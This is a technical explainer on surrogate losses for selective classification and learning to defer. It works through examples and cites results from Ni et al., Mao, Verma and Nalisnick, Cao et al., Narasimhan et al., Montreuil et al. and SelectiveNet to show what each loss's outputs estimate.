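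One argument for learning only the regions is that the guarantee can be stronger. With the reject-option hinge and a threshold of 1/2, the system's excess loss over the optimum is at most 2c times its excess surrogate loss. Yuan and Wegkamp's general bound for the logistic loss contains a square root, so reducing the excess surrogate loss by a factor of 100 reduces the bound by only a factor of 10. The gap between the two bounds narrows if few inputs have probabilities close to the thresholds. Errors in η far from the thresholds are harmless; for example, estimating 0.99 when the true value is 0.95 changes no decision at this rejection cost.

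Another way to avoid estimating probabilities works for any number of labels. Cao, Cai and colleagues describe this method, by Charoenphakdee and colleagues, in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*. It splits the problem into one yes-or-no problem per label, each testing whether the label's probability exceeds 1 − c. A false "yes" has a loss of 1 − c and a false "no" has a loss of c, which puts the boundary at 1 − c. For label 1 on type B, "yes" has an expected loss of 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225 and "no" has 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175, so the best answer is "no". The best answer for label 0 is also "no", so no label passes and the system refuses. When c is below 1/2, at most one label can pass. Developers can solve each yes-or-no problem with a loss that requires learning only the boundary.

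### Which statistic a loss reveals

*Property elicitation* is the theory of what minimising a loss reveals about a probability distribution. A loss elicits a statistic if reporting that statistic minimises the expected loss. Squared error elicits the mean, absolute error elicits the median, and 0-1 loss elicits the most probable value. The true abstention loss elicits only the decision that Chow's rule gives.

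A surrogate is consistent only if distributions that share an optimal score also share an optimal decision. The logistic loss meets this requirement because each score corresponds to a single value of η. The reject-option hinge meets it with the coarsest possible grouping: η below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. The ordinary hinge fails because it groups 0.55 with 0.95, even though the system should refuse at 0.55 and answer at 0.95.

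The same theory explains how to build a loss that elicits only the decision. At margins of 1, 0 and −1, the reject-option hinge has values of 0, 1 and 4. Multiplied by 0.25, these are the true losses for a right answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. In 2019, Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner studied the general construction, which assigns each decision to a point, copies the true losses to those points and joins them with flat pieces to make a convex function. They proved that every convex loss made of finitely many flat pieces is a consistent surrogate for some loss over a finite set of decisions.

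Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal had already built such a loss for many labels. It represents each label as a string of binary digits, so ten outputs are enough for 1,000 labels. In the basic version, with a refusal cost of 1/2, the optimal output is either the corner of a cube assigned to the most probable label or the cube's centre, which means refusal. The probabilities of 1,000 labels can't be recovered from ten outputs that take only these values.

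The choice of loss also determines what a rejector learns from a fixed classifier's recorded errors. Squared error, as in loss regression, gives the error probability on each type. On the same data, absolute error would give the median of the recorded zeros and ones, which is 0, 0, 1 and 0 for the four types, so the rejector would learn only whether the classifier is wrong more than half the time on each type.

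### Why a separate rejector fails with three labels

So far the refusal has come from the same scores as the answer. Another design trains a classifier with one score g_k per label and, alongside it, a separate rejector with a real-valued output r, which refuses when r is zero or below. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri showed that this can work with two labels. Ni and colleagues studied what happens with more. One of their natural extensions has the following loss on an example with label y, if exponential functions are used throughout:

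Σ_{k≠y} exp(−α(g_y − g_k)) · exp(αr) + c · exp(−βr).

The first part grows when the classifier does badly and r is high, and the second grows when r is low. The positive constants α and β set the balance between them.

Ni and colleagues derive a condition on the slope of the average loss with respect to r, at r = 0 and with the classifier's scores at their best values. The slope must be zero or negative when the top label's probability is at least 1 − c, and zero or positive when it is at most 1 − c. The slope must therefore be zero whenever the top label's probability equals 1 − c, however the other labels split the remaining probability.

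With two labels there is nothing to divide. At a cost of 0.25 the boundary case is always 0.75 and 0.25, and the designer can choose β/α to make the slope zero there. With three labels, the probabilities could be (0.75, 0.25, 0) or (0.75, 0.125, 0.125). The best answer is wrong 25% of the time in both cases, but the classification part of the loss is different. At its minimum it equals

M = Σ_{j<k} 2√(η_j η_k),

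which is 0.87 in the first case and 1.47 in the second. The slope is αM − βc, so β/α would have to be 3.46 for the first and 5.90 for the second.

Either choice causes bad decisions. With 3.46, the rejector rejects an input with probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), where the best answer has a 10% chance of error. With 5.90, it accepts one with probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0), where the best answer has a 50% chance of error. The optimal r is still a graded score, but it depends on M, which measures how spread out all the label probabilities are, while the right decision depends only on the largest one.

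Ni and colleagues also proved that logistic versions of these losses fail. They explicitly left open whether every loss with a separate rejector must fail.

Their experiments show the effect, though not perfectly. On artificial data with eight classes, they set β to satisfy one side of the condition at a time. The setting that should accept too much refused nothing at costs of 0.2 and 0.4, while a cross-entropy classifier with a confidence threshold refused 28.3% and 17.3%. The setting that should refuse too much refused 28.8% at a cost of 0.4, more than the cross-entropy classifier, but only 23.2% at 0.2, which was less. On yeast, a real dataset with ten classes and 1,000 training examples, the systems with separate rejectors refused every test input even at a cost of 0.4.

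### Ways around the result

As a remedy, Ni and colleagues recommend dropping the separate rejector. They train a classifier with cross-entropy and refuse when its largest estimated probability is at most 1 − c, which they prove is consistent for any number of labels. This method learns the probability of every label, and it matched or beat the alternatives on all five of their real datasets. A method that trains a separate logistic output for each label is also consistent, but it did worse than cross-entropy on all five. Ni and colleagues suspect that it estimated probabilities poorly because its outputs don't have to sum to 1.

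Cao and colleagues instead make refusal an extra class. Each training example counts twice, once with its true label at weight 1 and once with the label "refuse" at weight 1 − c, where c is the cost of refusing. For type B with c = 0.25, the weights are 0.70 for label 1, 0.30 for label 0 and 0.75 for refusal, so refusal has the largest weight. For type A, label 1 has the largest weight, at 0.95 against 0.75 for refusal. Training with any loss that is consistent for ordinary classification and treats all classes alike will find the class with the largest weight.

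The loss again determines what the outputs contain. With cross-entropy, which makes this the abstention case of Mozannar and Sontag's deferral loss, the outputs match the weights divided by their total, 1.75. The probability of "refuse" is then 0.43 on every type, so only the label outputs contain information about the input. With mean absolute error, which is one minus the estimated probability of the correct class, nearly all the probability goes to the winning class, so the outputs show only the decision.

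It is also possible to keep the separate rejector. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) answered the question that Ni and colleagues had left open, and Mao presents the result in full. For losses of this general form, the lowest average value of the classification part must depend only on the largest label probability. M fails this test, but mean absolute error passes, because its lowest average value is 1 − max_k η_k, which is the lowest achievable risk ρ*. With α = β = 1, the best rejector output minimises ρ* · exp(r) + c · exp(−r), so

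r = ½ log(c/ρ*).

On the four types this is 0.80, −0.09, 0.80 and −0.29. The classifier's confidence is useless because it approaches complete certainty even on type D, but the lowest achievable error rate on each type can be calculated from the rejector's score. Mao also identifies two other losses that pass the test but warns that all three may be hard to optimise.

Mao's two-stage method avoids the restriction. Developers first train a classifier h with any standard consistent loss. They then fix it and train the rejector with

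1{h(x) ≠ y} · Φ(−r) + c · Φ(r),

where Φ is a decreasing function such as exp(−t). The first term contains the classifier's actual errors, so the spread of the other label probabilities no longer matters. In an equivalent version with an extra score for refusal, Mao tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a refusal cost of 0.05. The average loss, counting both errors and refusals, was 3.22%, compared with 4.48% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss and 3.62% for a version that Cao and colleagues used. The two-stage method also did best on the two other image datasets.

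With the exponential function, the best output is ½ log(c/ρ_h), where ρ_h is the fixed classifier's own error probability. For the example's classifier, this gives scores of 0.80, −0.09, −0.67 and −0.29 for types A to D. Type C now has the lowest score because this classifier is wrong on 95% of type C inputs. With a classifier that answers 1 on every type, the score for C rises to 0.80.

Replacing the exponential with the hinge, Φ(t) = max(0, 1 − t), changes the optimal scores to 1, −1, −1, −1. With a rejection cost of 0.25, this rejector makes the same decisions, and its target still depends on the classifier's errors. But it gives the same score to B, where the classifier is wrong 30% of the time, and C, where it is wrong 95% of the time.

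## What do the main deferral losses make the deferral output equal to?

Mao's two-stage score for abstention can be converted into the classifier's error probability because the refusal cost c is a known constant. In deferral, c is replaced by the expert's chance of error, which varies from input to input and isn't known in advance. The deferral output could therefore reflect the expert's accuracy, the classifier's accuracy or a combination, depending on the loss. With unlimited data, all the standard losses lead to optimal decisions, so the difference matters mainly when someone interprets the output's numerical value or changes the cost of consulting the expert.

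Let a be the expert's accuracy at an input, which is 0.80, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50 for types A to D. The probabilities of label 1 for these types are 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.55. As before, the optimum of joint training depends only on a and the label probabilities, not on the example's fixed classifier.

### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag give the network one output for each label and one more for deferral. A softmax function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The loss on one example is

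−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log p_defer.

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. The second applies only when the expert is right, and it falls as the deferral output rises. On those examples, raising either the true label's output or the deferral output lowers the loss, but the two can't sum to more than 1.

Averaged over the possible labels and expert answers at one input, the loss is

−Σ_k η_k log p_k − a · log p_defer.

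A sum of this form is lowest when the outputs are proportional to their weights. The label weights η_k sum to 1 and deferral has weight a, so the total is 1 + a and the optimum is

p_k = η_k / (1 + a), p_defer = a / (1 + a).

| Input type | Output for label 1 | Output for label 0 | Deferral output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.528 | 0.028 | 0.444 | answer |
| B | 0.368 | 0.158 | 0.474 | defer |
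| C | 0.528 | 0.028 | 0.444 | answer |
| D | 0.367 | 0.300 | 0.333 | answer |

The system defers when the deferral output is at least as large as the largest label output, which gives the joint optimum. But the deferral output doesn't measure the probability that deferring is right or how close the decision was. Type A has a higher deferral output than type D, although the best classifier beats the expert by 15 percentage points on A and by only 5 on D.

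### Estimates above one

The expert's accuracy can be recovered from the deferral output by inverting the formula:

a = p_defer / (1 − p_defer).

For type B, this gives 0.474/0.526 = 0.90. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) showed why the conversion can fail. The deferral output never exceeds 1/2 at the optimum, but the softmax allows a trained network to exceed 1/2, and any such output converts to a "probability" above 1. On type B, an output 0.05 too high converts to 1.10.

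Verma and Nalisnick give an extreme case in which the expert is always right and the two labels are equally likely. The optimal outputs are 0.25 for each label and 0.50 for deferral. A network that put 0.99 on deferral would make the same correct decision, and its output might look more sensible because the classifier is useless and the expert is perfect. But its implied expert accuracy would be 9,900%. Verma and Nalisnick suggest that in practice training may settle on solutions like this one, which perform well but don't minimize the loss.

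They tested for the problem on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The estimated expert accuracy was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images. After they rounded those estimates down to 1, the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the estimated probability and how often the expert was actually right, was 7.58%, compared with 3.01% for their own loss. Rounding down also left many images with an estimated probability of 1 that the expert was right, although the expert was right at most 75% of the time on any class.

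Using the deferral output itself as the estimate was much worse. In a test with an expert who was always right on seven classes and guessed on the other three, with a 10% chance of being right, the calibration error was 37.15%. Most of this error comes from the formula, so better training would not have fixed it. A network at the exact optimum that could tell the classes apart would output 0.50 on the seven classes and 0.09 on the other three, which gives a calibration error of about 35%.

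### Losses that give the expert's accuracy directly

Verma and Nalisnick's *one-vs-all loss* replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no problem for each output. For each label, the question is whether it is the true one, and for deferral, whether the expert is right. With the logistic loss φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−t)) and raw scores g, the loss is

φ(g_y) + Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k) + 1{m = y} · φ(g_defer) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g_defer).

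Only the last two terms involve the deferral score, and on average they equal the logistic loss from the previous section with a in place of η. So the best deferral score is the log-odds that the expert is right, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−g_defer)), converts it back to a. The raw deferral scores for A to D are 1.39, 2.20, 1.39 and 0. The scores for label 1 are again 2.94, 0.85, 2.94 and 0.20, so the system defers only on B.

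Verma and Nalisnick also compared the two losses on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 images of skin lesions. Their simulated expert was a neural network that also received details such as the patient's age and was right 74% of the time. The distance between the distributions of estimated and true expert error was 26.72 with the extra-class loss and 8.02 with the one-vs-all loss. On three datasets, the one-vs-all system was also at least about as accurate as the strongest alternative.

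In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023), Cao, Mozannar and colleagues traced the problem to symmetry rather than to softmax. A symmetric loss treats every output the same way, so deferral is just one more class. They proved that a consistent deferral loss built from a symmetric classification loss always has an unbounded estimator of the expert's accuracy. Any bounded estimator is a modified version of an unbounded one, as when Verma and Nalisnick rounded the estimate down.

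A one-vs-all loss can have the same defect. Suppose we train with the usual one-vs-all loss on the true label and, when the expert is right, add a second copy of the loss with "defer" as the correct class. At each input, the first copy trains the deferral output toward "no" with weight 1, and the second trains it toward "yes" with weight a. The optimal deferral output is therefore a/(1 + a), as with softmax. Verma and Nalisnick's version avoids this because it trains the deferral output toward "no" only when the expert is wrong.

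Cao and colleagues' own solution, the *asymmetric softmax*, applies an ordinary softmax to the labels alone and computes the deferral output as

q_defer = exp(g_defer) / (exp(g_defer) + R), where R = Σ_k exp(g_k) − max_k exp(g_k).

R is the total for all labels except the most probable one. The largest label output can be written in the same form, with the top label's score in place of g_defer and the same R. Whichever has the higher raw score therefore has the higher probability, and the system can compare the two directly. The loss adds the label's cross-entropy to a yes-or-no cross-entropy for the expert:

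−log p_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − q_defer).

At the optimum, the label outputs equal η_k and the deferral output equals a, but only after the transformation. If we scale the exponentiated label scores to sum to 1, the exponentiated deferral score is 0.20 on type A, 2.70 on B and 0.45 on D. It is lower on A than on D, even though the expert is much better on A, because the raw score has to be interpreted relative to R, which depends on label noise.

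Cao and colleagues tested four losses on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on two datasets with real human answers. The CIFAR-100 expert was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the rest. The table gives the calibration error of the estimated expert accuracy, with any estimate above 1 counted as 1.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | Hate speech | ImageNet-16H |
|---|---|---|---|
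| Extra class with softmax (symmetric) | 18.70% | 3.95% | 22.92% |
| One-vs-all, symmetric | 7.47% | 1.77% | 11.68% |
| One-vs-all, Verma and Nalisnick | 6.10% | 1.73% | 11.57% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 5.58% | 1.53% | 8.13% |

The asymmetric softmax did best on all three, but symmetry explains only part of the pattern. The symmetric one-vs-all loss has the same distorted optimum as the extra-class loss, yet its errors were close to those of Verma and Nalisnick's version. Its separate outputs may be less prone to the overconfidence that pushes a softmax above 1/2. The losses also differed little when the expert knew only 20 of the 100 classes, with calibration errors between 4.34% and 5.57%.

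Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, separate the two tasks completely. Their *decoupled loss* uses a softmax for the labels and an independent logistic output u for the expert. With one expert it is

−log p_y − λ · [1{m = y} · log u + 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − u)],

where λ is a positive weight. No score appears in both parts, so each part has its own optimum, p_k = η_k and u = a, whatever the value of λ. With one expert and λ = 1, the formula is the same as that of a hybrid loss that Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022), proposed for consultations without a fixed cost. The later paper's contribution is mainly the extension to several experts and the analysis of how training behaves.

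### A score relative to the expert

Narasimhan and colleagues also proposed a two-stage loss, which brings the example's fixed classifier back in. Developers first train a classifier h and freeze it. They then train a rejector score r, which defers when r is positive, with

1{h(x) ≠ y} · φ(r) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−r).

A classifier error pushes r up, and an expert error pushes it down. If ρ_h is the classifier's error probability at an input, the average loss there is ρ_h · φ(r) + (1 − a) · φ(−r). Setting the slope to zero gives the optimal output, after the logistic function, as

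ρ_h / (ρ_h + 1 − a),

which is the classifier's error divided by the sum of the two errors.

| Input type | Classifier's error | Expert's error | Output | Output after a model swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The threshold is 0.5, so the system defers on B and C, which matches the fixed-model optimum. In the last column, the new classifier predicts 1 for every type. The output for type C falls from 0.83 to 0.20, but the optimal deferral outputs of the joint losses stay the same.

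The two-stage output thus depends on this particular classifier, but only through its error rate relative to the expert's. The output is 0.5 whether both have an error rate of 2% or both have an error rate of 40%. No amount of data would distinguish these cases, because examples that both get right add nothing to the loss, and the number of such examples is what distinguishes an easy input from a hard one.

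The output is also a ratio of errors, while the benefit of deferring is the difference between the classifier's error and the expert's. An input with a classifier error of 2% and an expert error of 0.5% has an output of 0.80, higher than type B's 0.75. Deferring on that input prevents 1.5 errors per 100 cases, and deferring on type B prevents 20. A hospital with capacity for only a few consultations would waste some of them if it deferred the inputs with the highest outputs first.

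Other two-stage losses produce different ratios. Montreuil and colleagues derived the optimum for a 2023 method by Mao and others that scores each option by how often it is right. With a single expert, the output is the expert's accuracy divided by the sum of the expert's and classifier's accuracies, which gives 0.46, 0.56, 0.94 and 0.48 for A to D. The decisions are the same, but the output for type B is 0.56 instead of 0.75. This output also equals 0.5 whenever the classifier and expert are equally accurate.

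### Adding a consultation cost

Suppose that consulting the expert carries a fixed penalty of 0.25 in addition to the loss from any error. A system with separate estimates of η and a can adapt to this penalty without retraining. On type B, the best answer is right 70% of the time. The expert is right 90% of the time, but subtracting the penalty leaves 65%, so the system should answer.

The two-stage output can't support this calculation. It is 0.75 for type B, where the error rates are 30% and 10%, and it would also be 0.75 if they were 60% and 20%. At a consultation cost of 0.25, the system should answer in the first case and defer in the second. Developers therefore have to include the cost during training, which changes the optimum to

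ρ_h / (ρ_h + 1 − a + 0.25).

The outputs for A to D become 0.10, 0.46, 0.68 and 0.38, and only type C remains above 0.5.

Training a second rejector at a different cost would, in principle, let us recover the error rates, which a single rejector's output does not determine. For type B, the ratio of expert error to classifier error is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33, without a cost, and 0.35/0.30, or 1.17, with a cost of 0.25. The difference of 0.83 must equal 0.25/ρ_h, so ρ_h is 0.30. Any errors in the two trained outputs would affect this estimate.

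The extra-class loss has a different problem with fixed costs, which Narasimhan and colleagues identified. They wrote the loss for a fixed cost c₀ so that every label, right or wrong, receives an additional weight of c₀. The optimal label outputs are then proportional to η_k + c₀, while the deferral output is proportional to a. With two labels and c₀ = 0.25, the type B outputs are 0.396 for label 1 and 0.375 for deferral, so the decision is correct. With 100 labels, the same probabilities for the best label and the expert would give 0.035 and 0.033. A trained network could easily get such a small difference wrong. In their CIFAR-100 experiment, the classifier's accuracy fell as c₀ rose, even on its training data. (Mozannar and Sontag's original formula is tighter and avoids the extra weight on examples that the expert gets right, but not on the others.)

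Narasimhan and colleagues compared two remedies. The first was the two-stage loss, with the cost included. The second used the hybrid loss at zero cost to estimate the label probabilities and the expert's error, then applied the cost. Both generally beat the existing losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the second did slightly better than the first. The two-stage loss did better on artificial data with linear models, which estimated the label probabilities poorly. With that loss, the rejector only has to learn whether the classifier's error exceeds the cost of deferring, which can be easier than estimating the label probabilities and the expert's error well.

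### Where the system's own reliability appears

At their optimum, the extra-class, one-vs-all, asymmetric and decoupled losses all produce a deferral output that reflects how likely the expert is to be right. This probability alone doesn't determine the decision. If it is a = 0.80, the system should answer when the best label has a probability of 0.95 and defer when it has a probability of 0.70. If the deferral output is higher for a second X-ray than for the first, the expert is more likely to be right on the second, but the classifier may be no worse.

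Any estimate of the system's own reliability is in its label outputs. For the last three losses, it is the largest label output. For the extra-class loss, it is the largest label output divided by 1 − p_defer. On type D, this gives 0.367/0.667 = 0.55, the probability that the system's own answer is right. An ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy already provides such estimates of the label probabilities. Training the system to defer adds an estimate of the expert's reliability, but not a separate estimate of the classifier's errors.

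The loss also affects how trustworthy the label outputs are. With one-vs-all, they need not sum to 1 before training reaches the optimum. Montreuil and colleagues give an example with three label outputs of 0.77, 0.73 and 0.69, which sum to 2.19, and an expert output of 0.70. The system answers because 0.77 is greater than 0.70. A softmax of the scores behind these label outputs would give about 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27, and the system would defer because its confidence in its own answer would be only 0.40, while the expert output would still be 0.70.

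When developers can't retrain a classifier, deciding when to defer requires good information about the classifier's mistakes as well as the expert's. Suppose that the example's classifier reports 90% confidence in its answer of 0 on type C, where that answer is wrong 95% of the time. A hospital that compared this confidence with a perfectly accurate expert estimate of 0.80 would keep the classifier's answer. With the two-stage output of 0.83, it would send these cases to the expert, because the training data for that loss include the classifier's actual mistakes.

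### Several experts

With more than one expert, the extra-class loss adds an output for each of them and a loss term for every expert who is right. If a_j is expert j's accuracy, the total weight is now 1 + Σ_j a_j, so expert j's optimal output is

a_j / (1 + Σ_i a_i).

An expert's output therefore depends on which other experts are available. If four identical copies of the expert are available for type B, the decision problem is the same, but each copy's output is 0.196, compared with 0.474 for the single expert, and the output for label 1 falls from 0.368 to 0.152. Dividing an expert's output by the sum of the label outputs still gives 0.90, so no information is lost at the optimum. But the gap between the outputs for deferring and answering shrinks from 0.105 to 0.043, so smaller training errors can reverse the decision.

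The copies also change how much each example counts in training, although they provide no new information. An example that all four copies get right has a total weight of 5, compared with 2 when there is a single expert. Training then concentrates on inputs where many experts agree on the right answer. This contributes to *underfitting*, in which a system learns even its training data poorly.

Montreuil and colleagues compared their loss with five earlier ones. They attribute PiCCE to Liu and others (2026) and the linear loss to Mao and others (2025).

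| Loss | Optimal output for expert j | Type B with one expert |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | a_j / (1 + Σ_i a_i) | 0.474 |
| PiCCE | depends on how the current scores rank the experts | 0.474 |
| Linear loss | 1 if expert j is the best option, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric softmax | a_j | 0.90 |
| One-vs-all | a_j | 0.90 |
| Decoupled | a_j | 0.90 |

PiCCE avoids the growing weights by including only one correct expert for each example, the one with the highest current score. Suppose that two experts are both right on 60% of cases, only the first is right on 20%, and only the second on 10%. Their accuracies are 80% and 70%. If the first has the higher score, all the shared successes count towards its output alone, and the two outputs move towards the ratio 0.80 to 0.10. If the second starts with the higher score, the ratio is 0.20 to 0.70, so the worse expert continues to score higher.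 Neither pair of numbers gives both experts' accuracies. Montreuil and colleagues ran an artificial test with a rare specialist. On cases that the specialist and another expert both got right, the system trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist, while the decoupled system chose the specialist with probability 0.994.

The linear loss is one minus the total output given to correct options. Its average is 1 − Σ_k η_k p_k − Σ_j a_j p_j, which is lowest when the most accurate option has an output of 1. On types A to D with one expert, the deferral outputs are 0, 1, 0 and 0. As with mean absolute error in abstention, these outputs show the decision but not how accurate the model or the expert is.

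### What happened in training

Montreuil and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 redundant simulated experts. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system and the accuracy of its classifier when the classifier answers every input. A classifier trained without experts was right on about 91% of images.

| Loss | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
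|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| One-vs-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 83.1% | 68.0% |
| Extra class | 81.5% | 71.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Linear loss | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |

With the extra-class loss, most of the lost accuracy came from deferral. With 32 experts, the classifier was right on 87.2% of images but the whole system was right on only 71.2%, so it was often sending images to experts who did worse than the classifier. We would expect this if the comparison between small, compressed outputs had become unreliable. With the linear loss, the classifier did no better than chance on ten classes, and system accuracy was the same for every number of experts, as it would be if the system always deferred.

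The asymmetric softmax shows that a loss with the right optimum can still train poorly. In theory it recovers both the label probabilities and every expert's accuracy, but its classifier fell to 68.0% accuracy with 32 experts. Montreuil and colleagues attribute this to R, the part of the deferral formula that contains the label scores. Because of R, errors in estimating the experts also affect the updates to the label scores, and these effects add up across experts. In their worked example with four experts, training raises one wrong label's score when it should lower it. The one-vs-all loss doesn't link its scores this way, and its classifier lost much less accuracy.

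The differences were much smaller on CIFAR-10H, which has answers from real people. This experiment froze a trained network and fitted only the final layer. With 20 human answers per image, the decoupled system was right 96.2% of the time, one-vs-all 96.0%, the extra-class loss 95.6% and the asymmetric softmax 95.3%. Apart from the linear loss, all the classifiers were right about 89% of the time. The large gaps on CIFAR-10 therefore seem to depend on training the whole network, the redundancy of the experts, or both.

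An experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, tested whether the extra-class loss's problems came from the loss itself or from the network's design. It started with eight specialist experts and duplicated them to make groups of 16 and 32. It compared the decoupled and extra-class losses across three network designs, including one with entirely separate networks for the labels and the experts. The decoupled loss did better in all 36 matched comparisons, and with separate networks it did better by 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Sharing features between the two tasks therefore can't be the only cause of the problems.

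The same dataset provided a test of relative scores. With one expert, the optimal deferral output of a two-stage router by Mao and others is the same error ratio as in Narasimhan and colleagues' loss. This router was right 90.4% to 91.2% of the time. The decoupled loss with separate networks reached about 95.5%, whether the networks were trained together or one after the other, so freezing the classifier first doesn't explain the router's lower accuracy. The router's optimal scores also get closer together as the number of experts grows. For a fixed gap in error rates, the difference between two options' scores is roughly inversely proportional to the number of experts, as long as the average error rate doesn't become negligible.

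These experiments measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the decoupled loss's expert outputs are correct as probabilities. A result on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest type from features of the land, gives some reason to doubt that they are. With five other models as experts, the decoupled loss was the only deferral method whose classifier did better than one trained without experts, at 94.1% against 92.9%. But the whole system was right only 93.4% of the time, so it would have done better by never deferring.

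## What does a selection head trained to a coverage target learn?

The losses so far needed either a refusal cost or an expert's answers. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) instead trains a neural network to meet a coverage target. Its *selection head*, a small output branch, gives each input a value g(x) between 0 and 1, and the system answers when g(x) is above a threshold. With unlimited data and capacity, the best g(x) is exactly 0 or 1 for almost every input, so it would not be a graded confidence score, though it looks like one.

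### Three heads and one loss

SelectiveNet has a shared body, which turns an image into a list of features, and three heads that use those features. The *prediction head* outputs label probabilities, and the selection head determines whether to use them. The *auxiliary head* also predicts the label, but developers discard it after training.

Let ℓ(x) be the prediction head's expected loss at x. The coverage C is the average of g(x), and τ is the target coverage. The loss for the prediction and selection heads is

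E[g(x) · ℓ(x)] / C + λ · max(0, τ − C)².

The first term is the selective risk, with each input weighted by g(x). The second penalizes coverage below the target. Geifman and El-Yaniv set the penalty's weight λ to 32. They average the sum of these terms with the auxiliary head's ordinary cross-entropy on all inputs.

### One cut-off for every input

To see what the selection head should output, we can hold the prediction head fixed and change g at a single input. Writing R for the selective risk, the slope of the loss with respect to g(x), per unit share of the data, is

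(ℓ(x) − R) / C − 2λ · max(0, τ − C).

Raising g(x) therefore lowers the loss whenever

ℓ(x) < R + 2λC · max(0, τ − C).

The right-hand side is the same for every input, so it acts as a cut-off. The best output is 1 if ℓ(x) is below the cut-off and 0 if it is above. An intermediate value can be optimal only if ℓ(x) equals the cut-off. Franc and colleagues proved that the same kind of threshold rule is optimal for a fixed coverage. Without the penalty, the cut-off would equal the current average loss, and the head would keep dropping inputs with above-average loss until only the easiest were left.

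For classification, ℓ is the cross-entropy (log loss), which depends on the classifier's confidence as well as its answers. With the confidences assumed earlier for the example's fixed classifier (0.95 on A, 0.70 on B, 0.90 on C and 0.55 on D), the best selection outputs at λ = 32 are as follows.

| Input type | Classifier's error | Expected log loss | Output, 50% target | Output, 75% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
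| A | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 1 |
| C | 0.95 | 2.19 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.98 |

Type B inputs make up a quarter of all inputs and all have the same loss. Their value of 0.97 is the point at which the gain from refusing a few more of them equals the extra penalty, rather than an estimate of any property of type B. A larger λ would move it closer to 1.

Here the log loss ranks the types in the same order as the error rate, but the two orders can differ. If the classifier reported 99% confidence on type B, its log loss there would rise to 1.39, twice the loss on D. The head would then accept D before B, although the classifier makes more errors on D.

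In practice, SelectiveNet trains the prediction head and the selection head together. With unlimited capacity, the prediction head gives the true label probabilities on accepted inputs, and its log loss equals their *entropy*, a measure of how spread out they are. At a 50% target, the system accepts A and C. This partition depends only on the labels, so swapping the model would not change it.

With two labels, ranking inputs by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by lowest achievable error rate, but with three or more labels the two orders can differ. Label probabilities of (0.50, 0.50, 0) have an entropy of 0.69, and (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) have an entropy of 0.95. SelectiveNet would accept the first input before the second, although the best answer is wrong 50% of the time on the first and 40% on the second.

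### Why the network needs an auxiliary head

An input with g(x) = 0 adds nothing to the selective risk, so the prediction head learns nothing from it. Early in training, this can reinforce an arbitrary choice of inputs. If the network happens to do slightly better on some inputs, the selection head raises g(x) for them, the prediction head then trains mostly on them, and its advantage on them grows.

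Suppose the target is 50% and the network starts by accepting A and D. The prediction head learns the right probabilities for those types, with log losses of 0.20 and 0.688. It has learned nothing about B and C and gives each label a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 0.693. This is slightly higher than the loss on D, so the selection head keeps accepting A and D. The average loss on accepted inputs is 0.44. Accepting A and C would reduce it to 0.20, but the network would have to learn type C first.

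Geifman and El-Yaniv added the auxiliary head to prevent this. They write that without it, the network focuses on a fraction of the training set before it has learned accurate basic features, and tends to overfit to the wrong subset. The auxiliary head trains the shared body on every input, but it doesn't train the prediction head's final layer on refused inputs, so the system may still answer badly on those inputs.

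Geifman and El-Yaniv's plots of the learned features suggest that refusal affects what the network learns. In an ordinary network, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed fairly separate clusters, whether or not a confidence threshold would refuse the images. In a SelectiveNet trained for 70% coverage, the refused airplanes, ships and birds overlapped heavily, and most refused images lay in one central cluster. They suggest that the network doesn't use capacity to separate images that it will refuse. A refusal may therefore be correct partly because the network stopped learning to classify that kind of image.

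### Real outputs are still graded

If trained selection heads reached their optimum, changing the threshold afterwards would be useless because the heads would give nearly all accepted inputs the same output. Geifman and El-Yaniv still had to change it because a fixed threshold didn't give the intended coverage on new data. For example, a CIFAR-10 network trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of test images. They chose each threshold on separate validation images, which don't need labels for this purpose.

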